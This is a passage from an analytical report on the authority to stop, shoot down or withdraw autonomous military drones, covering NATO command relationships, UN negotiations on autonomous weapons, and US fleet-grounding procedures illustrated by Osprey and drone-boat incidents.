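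None of these accounts names the person who gave the order. Frank Hartnett, a spokesman for Air Forces Central, said publicly only that the order to engage came after "exhausting all options to establish positive control", according to Smithsonian magazine. Based on air-defence doctrine, a reasonable guess is that the area air defence commander or a delegate made the decision.

Russia destroyed one of its own S-70 Okhotnik drones over Ukraine on 5 October 2024. The S-70 is a large, stealthy combat drone, and Russia had only a handful. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported that day Ukraine's claim that it had shot down a Russian warplane. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, videos showed a Russian fighter, probably an Su-57, hitting the drone with a short-range missile.

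RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) also attributes the shoot-down to Russia and describes the drone as flying uncontrolled. British military intelligence judged that Russia had probably lost control, tried to regain it and waited until the last moment before destroying the drone, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*. Russia probably wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands.

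Again, the public does not know who gave the order. RBC-Ukraine reported an unconfirmed claim by pro-war Russian channels that the shoot-down was ordered after the operator lost control, but the report does not identify a commander.

The Russian fighter may have been close by from the start. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* cites a report that an Su-57 and the S-70 took off together on an operational test flight. If it was a test flight, the drone may not have counted as fielded under the American definition. It was armed, though. TWZ's *Russia’s S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter* reports that photographs of the wreckage showed at least one guided glide bomb.

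The Reaper fell in a remote area, but the S-70 came down near a front-line town. ABC News described photographs of its charred remains after it had landed on a house, which caught fire. The shoot-down did not keep the technology from Ukraine, whose forces recovered the wreckage, including a largely intact outer wing.

Both forces needed a fighter close enough to reach a single, fairly large aircraft. A force that lost control of fifty small loitering munitions could hardly send a fighter after each one.

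### Many drones over someone else's ground

Suppose the truck-hunting mission uses 20 drones instead of one, all under the same operator. An infantry platoon near the search box sees the buses. The platoon belongs to the unit responsible for that ground, but the drones belong to a unit 40 km away.

The ground unit's chain of command may have considerable formal authority over the attack. A land commander normally sets a fire support coordination line and controls attacks on the near side of it. Beyond the line, an attacking force must coordinate with affected commanders. In exceptional cases, with the joint force commander's approval, the force may attack even when coordination is impossible, and its commander accepts the added risk of hitting friendly troops.

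The officer who manages the airspace can set routes and restrictions for the drones, but this power does not override commanders' authority to approve or refuse combat operations.

Even if the land commander has the authority to stop the attack, the platoon's warning still has to reach the operator. Suppose it goes from the platoon to its headquarters, then to the drone unit's headquarters, then to the operator. If each step takes 30 seconds, a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 2.7 km before the operator hears about the buses. A pilot talking directly to a controller on the ground could hear the same warning in a few seconds.

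The operator then has to know which drones to stop. The platoon can report where the buses are but probably not which of the 20 drones is about to attack them. Stopping all 20 would protect the buses best, but it would also end every legitimate attack in the box. Air defenders deal with a similar problem by giving each tracked object a label that different units can share.

They can also apply a weapons control status to a particular volume of airspace. A drone force could similarly let the ground unit declare a hold over part of the box. If the drones could receive and obey a new boundary during the mission, the operator would not need to work out which drone was dangerous.

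Giving the platoon its own device for stopping the drones would be faster. This would come closest to letting anyone call a cease-fire, but the enemy could capture the device, and a frightened or mistaken soldier could use it to call off an attack that other troops needed. A reasonable compromise might be to let the platoon order only a short pause, after which the drone unit's commander would have to decide whether to continue.

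The practice of letting junior people stop an attack carries over only partly to drones. The operator can still stop the drones without asking a senior commander. But the person who first sees the mistake may be in another unit, with no authority over the operator and no quick way to reach them. Joint air-defence doctrine calls for unambiguous authorities for the people managing a battle. A drone mission's orders could meet that standard by naming who may order a stop, which drones the order covers and which channel to use.

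### What the Autonomous Warfare Command would change

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would add another headquarters to this arrangement. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Each armed service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

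The Pentagon memo of 30 November describes the new command's mission as leading the department in autonomous warfare. According to Vincent, the command is to work with the armed services and manufacturers to build affordable drones quickly and in large numbers, and to keep them working. This mostly concerns producing, supplying and adapting drones. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention who could order the drones to stop or who would control them during a mission.

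If the new command mainly supplies drones and trained units to other combatant commanders, those commanders would presumably keep the power to stop them. An operator in the Pacific would still answer, through their unit, to the commander there. If the new command instead kept operational control of its drones while they flew in another commander's region, both headquarters would need to know whose stop order took priority. The published plans do not settle which model the Pentagon will use.

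Some of the answers depend on Congress, because creating a new combatant command of this kind requires a change in the law. Under the memo, officials have until 31 December 2026 to confer with Congress about the command's powers over acquisition and its "service-like authorities". These powers, some of which Special Operations Command already has, concern equipping and organising forces. They do not by themselves include the power to abort another commander's mission.

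According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary is already near the top of the operational chain and could in principle give the new command control over particular drone missions. The memo contains no such delegation. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, nearly nine months before the target date for the command's initial capability. Until the secretary or Congress decides otherwise, the authority to stop a system stays with the existing chain of command.

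## NATO, allied and international rules

In a coalition, a drone can belong to one country while an officer from another directs its mission, so two chains of command may have a claim to stop it. The published rules on military AI and autonomous weapons are little help in choosing between them. Under several of these rules, it should be possible to switch a system off, but the order is left to whoever commands the system. In a NATO operation, that depends on how much authority each country handed over when it contributed its forces.

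### What the allies have published

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in October 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under the principle of governability, AI applications should let people take steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour.

Like the Pentagon's "Governable" principle, NATO's principle covers only unintended behaviour. Its wording is a little looser, because it mentions deactivation only as an example of a possible response. An ally that responded to a fault by telling its crews to stop launching that type of drone could arguably claim to have complied.

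NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI are a political commitment. NATO set up a review board in 2022 to help put them into practice, partly through a certification standard, but the board has no role in running missions.

Britain's defence AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set before launch. A British loitering munition without an abort link could therefore comply if its limits were tight enough. JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's rulebook on dependable AI, turns the policy into instructions for defence staff. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, whose job is to oversee how the organisation develops and uses it, not to call off strikes.

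Australia, a close ally outside NATO, described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The controls begin with design and legal review, continue with training, the weapon's settings and the rules of engagement, and end with an evaluation after the mission. They can include an abort button, but the approach does not depend on one.

In a 2017 paper for the same UN group, the Netherlands defined an autonomous weapon as one that people deploy on the understanding that an attack, once launched, "cannot be stopped by human intervention". It still considered such a weapon under human control, because people choose the target criteria and decide to launch it.

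The imaginary truck-hunting drone from the first section is not an autonomous weapon under that definition as long as its abort link works, but it is one under the American definition with or without the link. Two allies could therefore agree to keep "autonomous weapons" out of a town and still disagree about whether the drone may fly there.

The text with the widest support is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. Its last measure calls for safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour by "disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

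| Text | On stopping a system | Does it bind? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021, kept in 2024) | Ability to take steps such as deactivation after unintended behaviour | Politically | Not specified |
| UK policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Human involvement suited to the context, live or through limits set in advance | Defence staff, as internal policy | Responsibility must be clear; no set rank for a stop order |
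| Australian paper (2019) | Layers of control from design to evaluation | No; it describes national practice | Commanders, within their orders |
| Dutch paper (2017) | Defines autonomous weapons as unstoppable after launch | No; it states a national position | People who set the criteria and decide to launch |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Safeguards such as the ability to deactivate deployed systems | No | Not specified |

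### What a country hands over to NATO

NATO owns few forces and borrows the rest from its members. Before an operation, the members agree to launch it by consensus in the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, and approve its plan and rules of engagement. Each country then offers units. When a country hands over a unit, a step NATO calls the transfer of authority, it states when the transfer takes effect, how much authority the NATO commander receives and what restrictions apply.

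A country that assigns forces to NATO always keeps full command of them. Full command covers every aspect of operations and administration and, as defined in NATO's glossary, exists only within national services. A NATO commander normally receives either operational command or operational control, which are both more limited. Operational command includes the power to assign missions and move units between subordinate commanders. Operational control lets the commander direct a unit for specific missions or tasks, usually with limits on function, time or place. It does not let the commander split the unit up and use its parts separately.

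Either kind of commander can give a subordinate tactical control, the detailed and usually local direction of movements that a task requires.

These terms can mislead Americans because US operational control is broader than NATO's. An American officer given "operational control" of an allied drone unit might assume they could send half its drones to another sector, but NATO's definition requires the owner's agreement for that.

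Full command matters most when a country dislikes an order. In June 1999 Russian troops occupied the airport at Pristina in Kosovo, and NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways. Mike Jackson, the British general who led NATO's force in Kosovo, refused, although Clark was his superior in the NATO chain. London backed Jackson, and the runways stayed open.

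### Caveats and red cards

A national caveat is a restriction that a country places on the forces it contributes. During NATO's mission in Afghanistan, for example, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. A country that lends a drone could forbid its use in towns or bar the crew from letting it attack without a live link.

Such a caveat is in effect a stop order that a government gives in advance. It binds the crew, but it limits the drone only if someone has also entered it in the mission settings.

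For air strikes, countries often keep a veto over individual targets as well. Each country posts an officer, known as the red card holder, to the headquarters that plans the strikes. Broadly, the headquarters picks a target, reviews it and assigns it to a country's aircraft. That country's officer checks the strike against national law, national rules of engagement and any caveats. If the officer plays the "red card", the aircraft does not attack.

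The red card takes one country's weapon out of the attack, but it doesn't protect the people on the ground, because the headquarters can offer the same strike to another country.

How well the veto works also depends on the information its holder has. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 in the American-led coalition bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch red card holder had let the strike proceed. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended heavily on American information about the target.

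Autonomous weapons make the red card harder to use. The officer who holds it can examine a particular building before a pilot bombs it, but cannot examine a truck that a drone will choose half an hour after launch. The officer can veto the search area, the hours of operation or the type of target. Once the drone is searching, a veto over an individual attack would have to take effect before the drone reaches its target, which takes a few minutes at most.

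### A Dutch drone under a German commander

Suppose the truck-hunting drone belongs to the Netherlands and has a Dutch crew. A German brigade commander has tactical control of it, and a NATO commander above the brigade has operational control. The buses then drive into the drone's search box, which is in Lithuania.

The Dutch operator can abort an attack on them immediately. The German commander can order the crew to abort or bring the drone back, because tactical control covers its movements during the task. The NATO commander can give the same orders. Even if both commanders want the mission to continue, the Netherlands can use its full command to withdraw the drone from it.

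The case is harder if the German commander orders a recall but the Dutch government wants the drone to keep searching. The crew should obey the German commander while the transfer of authority lasts. The Netherlands could take the drone back, but the drone would then be flying a national mission in Lithuanian airspace, which would require Lithuania's permission.

Lithuania can end the mission by refusing that permission, even if no Lithuanian officer is in the drone's chain of command. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops on its territory at any time, without formalities. But withdrawing consent does not give Lithuania control of the drone, so a Lithuanian official would still have to reach someone who can give the Dutch crew an order.

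The authority to destroy the drone is less clear. The Netherlands can send a destruct signal to its own drone if the drone accepts one. NATO's definition of tactical control covers directing movements and does not mention destroying an ally's equipment. In an emergency, the German commander could probably order the drone destroyed to save lives, but would be relying on the rules of engagement.

If the link is dead, someone has to shoot the drone down. The NATO air-defence commander could order this under the rules of engagement, and Lithuania could order it under its authority over its airspace. The nearest fighter may well belong to yet another ally. In September 2025, when Russian drones entered Poland, Dutch F-35s helped shoot them down.

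None of the policies in the table specifies which order the crew should follow if the Dutch and German commanders disagree and the drone is seconds from a bus, or whether the German headquarters should have its own means of sending a stop command. The two countries could settle both points before the drone flies, in the terms of the transfer or a separate agreement.

A sensible default for a drone hunting trucks would be to let a stop order from either country take effect immediately and have the two countries argue about it afterwards. This would not be a sensible default for a gun defending a ship.

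### What the UN expert group wrote

An international treaty could in principle impose the same minimum duty on all these countries. The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting under a Dutch chair.

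The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari quotes this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

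According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded just before the adoption that the group understood this passage to cover systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. On that understanding, the passage also covers a system that chooses among targets in a category people have given it, whereas a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves is a "specific group". The truck-hunting drone therefore fits the description, as it does the American definition. A missile battery with an automatic mode might fit the description even while its crew is using the semi-automatic mode.

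Sari points out that the parts of such a system need only be "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination may change from one attack to the next. This makes a duty to deactivate "the system" harder to apply, because switching off one launcher could stop a single weapon while the rest of the network passes the same target to another.

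The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states "should" ensure that people can deactivate autonomous weapons "in a timely manner", that the weapons have mechanisms to destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves, or both. States should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own, and keep it within a defined perimeter.

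Because of the words "and/or", a munition that nobody can contact after launch would meet the deactivation measure if it destroyed itself when its time ran out, even though nobody could call off an attack before then. The draft also gave no figures for "timely" or for the permitted time and area. It called for a "responsible chain of command and control" without specifying who in that chain may order a stop.

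The text still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon when the group's last session began, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September. The group then cut a good deal from the text in four days. In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21 compared the final report with the chair's draft of June 2026 and found that the group had removed the limit on the number of engagements and a ban on using these weapons if their effects could not be anticipated and limited.

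The magazine also reports the deletion of a clause against material changes to a weapon's targets or mission settings without human approval. But the United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye's delegate was still discussing a paragraph on human-authorised mission parameters a few hours before the adoption. Some version of the clause may have survived, or the group may have dropped it that evening.

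한겨레21's list of deletions includes neither the deactivation measure nor the limits on duration and area, which is weak evidence that the group kept them in some form. The limits go back further than the deactivation measure. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group had already said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

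Even if the deactivation measure survived, it is not binding. The group had no mandate to write a treaty, and Türkiye stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant human control. Türkiye also gave a non-exhaustive list of paragraphs containing the word "must", which did not include the paragraph on mission parameters.

### A binding duty or national discretion

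States that want a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. Austria warned in September that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Dutch drone in Lithuania is a small example, because the three governments involved may each have a different idea of what the crew must be able to stop.

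The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the person who launches an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Limits on time and area, and a way of switching the weapon off, reduce what can go wrong while the person lacks this knowledge.

In September 2025, Pakistan defined human control as the power to act on a judgment, including the ability to halt an attack already under way, according to 한겨레21. If a treaty adopted that definition, a weapon that nobody could contact after launch would have trouble complying, even if it carried a timer.

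Singapore made the best argument against so broad a duty. A proposed edit would have required people to remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout a system's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The exchange is in the transcript of the last session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

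Israel argued at the same session that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Canada wanted the measures to depend on context and did not regard them as obligations that must all be met. Canada's request is reasonable because a warship's gun and a loitering munition need different means of stopping them, but it would let a state decide that, in its context, a munition needs none.

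Singapore is right about constant control, but its objection does not defeat the narrower duty in the December draft. Sailors may be unable to judge each shot a Phalanx gun takes at an incoming missile, but they can still switch the gun off when an airliner approaches. The ICRC similarly said that where a measure contained the word "can", a user must be able to carry it out but need not do so in every attack. It added that the measures reflect existing military practice and set no maximum area or duration.

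If the ICRC is right about existing practice, a binding duty would require little change from careful armed forces. It would matter more for states that would otherwise field weapons without such limits, but those states are the least likely to sign. Other governments would also have difficulty checking compliance, since a deactivation function may exist only in software.

Russia sees no need for any new restrictions. It argues that existing law covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own "forms and methods" of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. It sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, including on human judgment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

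### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Over 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of its text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a large majority was not enough to start negotiations.

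The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

At about 2 a.m. on the last night of talks, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. both had been removed. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a "non-committal process" that gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move to binding rules.

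Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks, according to JURIST. This is partly right, because the group now has the task of producing an instrument and a deadline for doing so. But Russia and the United States can still block a treaty in the CCW, as they could before November. The new mandate also does not guarantee that the instrument will include a duty to make weapons stoppable.

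States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. In a coalition, a treaty member's drone might have to carry an off switch while an American drone searching the same area did not.

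## Withdrawing a whole type of system from service

When an operator stops a drone from attacking the wrong target, other drones of the same type may have the same fault. Suppose the Army has issued 5,000 of the imaginary truck-hunting drones, and their newest software mistakes some buses for trucks. Someone has to decide whether every unit must stop using that version, and then make sure they all hear about the decision.

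### Approvals that nobody has a procedure to revoke

Under the Department of Defense directive, most autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The directive's flow chart ends with an instruction to proceed or an instruction not to develop or field the system. The chart does not cover weapons that troops already have, and the directive does not explain how to revoke an approval.

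The directive relies on monitoring once a weapon is in the field. The director of operational testing sets standards for the data that weapons programmes collect. The service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. The directive does not specify whether units may keep using the weapon during those tests.

The officials who approved a weapon can presumably revoke that approval, and the defence secretary can certainly order forces to stop using the weapon. Combatant commanders must use each weapon in keeping with its approval, so a revocation would bind them. But nobody has a duty to propose one, and the reviewers have no deadline for deciding. Weapons exempt from the senior review have no senior approval to revoke.

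A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the reviewers approved. This rule covers only modified weapons, so it does not require a new review of an unmodified weapon even if the enemy has learned how to fool it. Fixing a fault in a drone's software could therefore trigger a new review, even though discovering the fault would not.

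### Safety messages in the Army

The services had ways of withdrawing faulty equipment long before this directive. The Department of the Army's *Army Equipment Safety and Maintenance Notification System* (2009) describes one in detail. The ranks and deadlines below come from its 2010 revision, and the Army may have changed some of them since.

Safety-of-flight messages cover crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and safety-of-use messages cover ground equipment. Both require units to act before they next use the equipment. An emergency message grounds all or part of a fleet at once. An operational message restricts what the equipment may do, so it could forbid a drone's autonomous mode while still letting operators pick the targets. A technical message deals with defects in material or workmanship and can also ground a fleet.

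Only the Army's chief of staff (its most senior general) or the vice chief can authorise an emergency message. If the risk stays high after the message's instructions have taken effect, only those two can return the fleet to use. The head of Army Materiel Command, which supplies and maintains the Army's equipment, approves most other safety messages and can delegate this to a brigadier general.

US forces let fairly junior people stop a single attack. Grounding a fleet requires someone much more senior, which is reasonable because a mistaken order could disarm units worldwide.

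A command that discovers a dangerous fault must immediately phone the responsible offices and reduce the danger locally. Officials have 24 hours to draft a formal emergency message, normally up to 72 hours to coordinate it and another 24 to send it, so the process can take five days. The message goes to about two dozen major commands, which must acknowledge it within 24 hours and pass it down to their units.

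The head of a major command, who must be at least a major general, may temporarily allow the equipment to be used despite the warning when combat or a life-or-death emergency is urgent enough to outweigh the danger. The commander must then notify the organisation that manages the equipment.

The procedure fits small drones badly, partly because the Army-wide message system applies only once a system reaches its initial operating capability. Until then, the programme manager is responsible for safety. But troops may use a prototype on operations before that point, which counts as fielding under the directive.

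The regulation also generally excludes malfunctions of ammunition and explosives. A loitering munition is both an uncrewed aircraft and a round of ammunition, so officials may first have to decide which procedure applies.

### How the Osprey fleet stopped flying

The V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft with tilting rotors, is a well-documented example of a grounding. One crashed off Yakushima, Japan, on 29 November 2023, killing all eight people on board. The Air Force's special operations command stood down its own Ospreys first, and on 6 December Naval Air Systems Command grounded every variant, according to Seapower's *NAVAIR STATEMENT ON V-22 Osprey Grounding* (2023). Investigators suspected a material failure but did not yet know its cause.

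The command let the aircraft fly again in March 2024, with extra safety controls. On 20 December 2024 it ordered crews to check the flight hours on each aircraft's proprotor gearboxes before the next flight (MilitarySpot, 2024). Aircraft whose gearboxes had reached a set number of hours could fly under the March controls, while aircraft with gearboxes below that number were given additional controls.

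Crews could follow this order because they had records for each gearbox, which gave the Navy an option between grounding every Osprey and grounding none.

An instruction from the Navy (2005) covers the engineering reviews behind decisions to withdraw a type of system from service. These reviews can lead to grounding aircraft or to a recommendation against launching a missile or using a munition. They apply to equipment that Naval Air Systems Command manages, so they generally don't cover drone boats.

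### Ammunition, accepted risks and software

Each service can suspend ammunition by lot, meaning a batch made under the same conditions. The Army does this under regulation AR 75-1, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates to July 2023. A unit can set a suspect lot aside immediately, but the organisation that manages that ammunition decides whether to suspend it more widely. The US supply system also has a category for suspended ammunition that troops may still use in emergency combat.

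A software version is a bit like an ammunition lot, because any fault in one copy should be in every copy. But unlike a shell's lot number, which is permanent, a drone's software version may change several times before anyone flies it.

Officials can also decide to keep using a system despite a known fault. Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's method for assessing safety hazards, rates the risk of each hazard by how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. The programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, a programme executive officer a serious one, and the service's acquisition executive a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must agree first.

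A fault that could kill someone falls into the most severe category of harm. If engineers judge it unlikely but possible during one drone's life, the overall risk is "serious" rather than "high". A programme executive officer could then keep 5,000 of the drones in use with the users' agreement, without asking the service's top acquisition official for approval.

Software rollback, or reinstalling an earlier version, may be the quickest fix. Because a rollback changes the system, the directive requires tests to confirm that the weapon's critical safety features still work. If the older version still falls within its original approval, it should not need another senior review. However, rolling back may restore a weakness that the newer version had corrected, such as poor resistance to jamming.

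| Tool | Who signs | How fast it reaches units | Can a field commander use the system anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army emergency safety message | Chief or vice chief of staff | Up to about five days, after immediate warnings by phone | Yes, if a major general or above grants an urgent exception |
| Other high-priority Army safety messages | Head of Army Materiel Command or a delegated general, in most cases | Up to about seven days | Same exception |
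| Naval aviation grounding bulletin | Naval Air Systems Command | Seven days after the 2023 Osprey crash | Normally not until the command clears the aircraft to fly |
| Ammunition suspension | Organisation that manages the ammunition | At once locally, longer across the force | Sometimes, in emergency combat |
| Risk acceptance under 882E | Programme manager, programme executive officer or acquisition executive | No general deadline | Yes, because acceptance permits continued use |
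| Software rollback | Usually the programme manager | Minutes for a connected drone, perhaps weeks for one in storage | Physically yes, if the faulty version is still installed |

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

The US Navy had three serious failures with drone boats off California between May and July 2025, during tests and training rather than operations. But the Navy was already buying one of the boats in quantity, the 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC) made by BlackSea Technologies. BlackSea was building dozens a month, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025).

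In May the Navy was launching 30 drone boats when some rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. More than a dozen failed, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The idle boats drifted and became a hazard to other vessels, although idling is often a sensible response to a fault. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

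In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. Neither account describes an order to stop using the software on other boats.

On 23 June a drone boat under tow in Channel Islands Harbor suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the command to a person, but the Navy did not tell DefenseScoop whether it came from a person or a technical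 fault.

This time, the people running the training halted it for a safety stand-down and began adding safety procedures. The halt covered their own activity, and DefenseScoop does not report a wider order to other units with BlackSea boats. A GARC had taken part in an exercise with the Royal Navy in the Baltic eleven days earlier.

In July a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the June accident both involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

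The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. L3Harris supplied autonomy software for some of the boats and stood by its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about what caused the accidents, so the pause does not show that L3Harris was at fault.

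Pausing a contract is also a poor substitute for a grounding order. It can stop a company's work on new software, but it does not require a crew to stop using the software already on its boat. The Navy also put the office that bought the boats under review, which could improve future purchases but would not keep a faulty boat in harbour.

None of these accounts describes an order withdrawing either type of boat, and both were in use a year later. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US Central Command used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a naval maintenance site at Bandar Abbas in Iran, and the Navy held its first live-fire exercise with a GARC. The Navy may well have fixed the faults by then, but the public cannot see which faults it fixed or who decided that the boats were ready, as it could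 to some extent with the Osprey.

On 5 August 2026 the Navy removed Rebecca Gassler, the official in charge of buying its robotic and autonomous systems, after eight months in the job. It also created a new manager for these systems, who reports to the Navy's second-ranking civilian official. *Navy removes the head of its drone program* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Navy blamed fragmented practices that had "dispersed accountability". A single manager could make it clearer who should order a system's withdrawal, although Barrett does not mention any new power to do so.

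### Why cheap weapons are harder to withdraw

There are only a few hundred Ospreys, and each has maintainers and a logbook. A cheap attack drone flies only once and may sit in a box with an infantry platoon until then. A grounding order has to reach that platoon, and someone there has to check the version of every drone.

The Pentagon has loosened control over small drones to get them to troops faster. In July 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the services to treat them as consumables and let colonels and Navy captains buy them for their own units. This probably speeds up supply, but headquarters may not know which units own a faulty model unless the services keep a common record of local purchases.

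The 2010 Army regulation called for a system that could trace individual items of larger equipment, so that the Army could send a safety message only to the affected units instead of standing down a whole fleet. For drones, such a system would need to record the software version as well as the serial number, and update the version whenever a unit installed new software.

Cheap drones are easier to withdraw in one respect, because a force can throw them away and buy others. That helps little if the replacements run the same software, or if drones are most of a unit's weapons.

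Withdrawal is also harder when foreign partners have the system. The Army's procedure requires officials to look up which foreign customers received the faulty equipment and notify them through the offices that manage US military assistance. But the notice does not bind another country's army, which may decide that a flawed drone is better than none.

A partner country may also stop using a system before the United States acts. Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024, after Ukraine's security service found that they crashed and missed their targets, according to TechCrunch. Anduril said such problems are typical of weapons development and do not indicate an underlying flaw. Other users of the drone would still want to know what the Ukrainians had found, but a US safety message includes a partner's findings only if someone reports them.

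Some faults need only a repair. After a Ghost X, another Anduril drone, failed during a US Army exercise in Germany, the company told Reuters that a rotor had caused the problem and had since been fixed. An Army spokesman still described the drone's performance as strong in several climates. A bad rotor on one drone may justify an inspection, while a software error could affect every drone that runs the same software.

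### The office that would supply the evidence

Rare faults are hard to find before fielding. If the truck-hunting drone attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 1,000 flights, testers who fly it 200 times have an 18 percent chance of seeing the fault. They would need nearly 3,000 flights for a 95 percent chance. If units then launched 5,000 drones once each, they could expect about five wrong attacks.

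The units involved might see those five as unrelated accidents. Someone has to collect the reports and notice that all five drones had the same software. One-way drones make this harder because the impact destroys their onboard records, leaving only the data they have already transmitted.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose office is separate from the services and their programme offices, would be a natural source of this evidence. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to at most 46 people (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader), roughly half its previous staff. The number working there in late 2026 may be different.

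The office may also lose two-thirds of its funding under the budget request for fiscal year 2027, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress could reject the cut. The Senate committee's version of the defence bill would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons perform as expected against an enemy that adapts.

The services have their own testers, who can still look for faults, but a smaller central office will have fewer people to check a service's assurance that a problem is rare or to compare reports about a drone that several services use. The cut seems badly timed because the Pentagon wants to field drones faster and in larger numbers.

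### Who should decide

The best argument for leaving withdrawals to the services is that they have the engineers, the maintenance records and the lines of communication to their units. They also know what a unit would have to do without the weapon. A central office might need days to get what it needs to know from a service's engineers.

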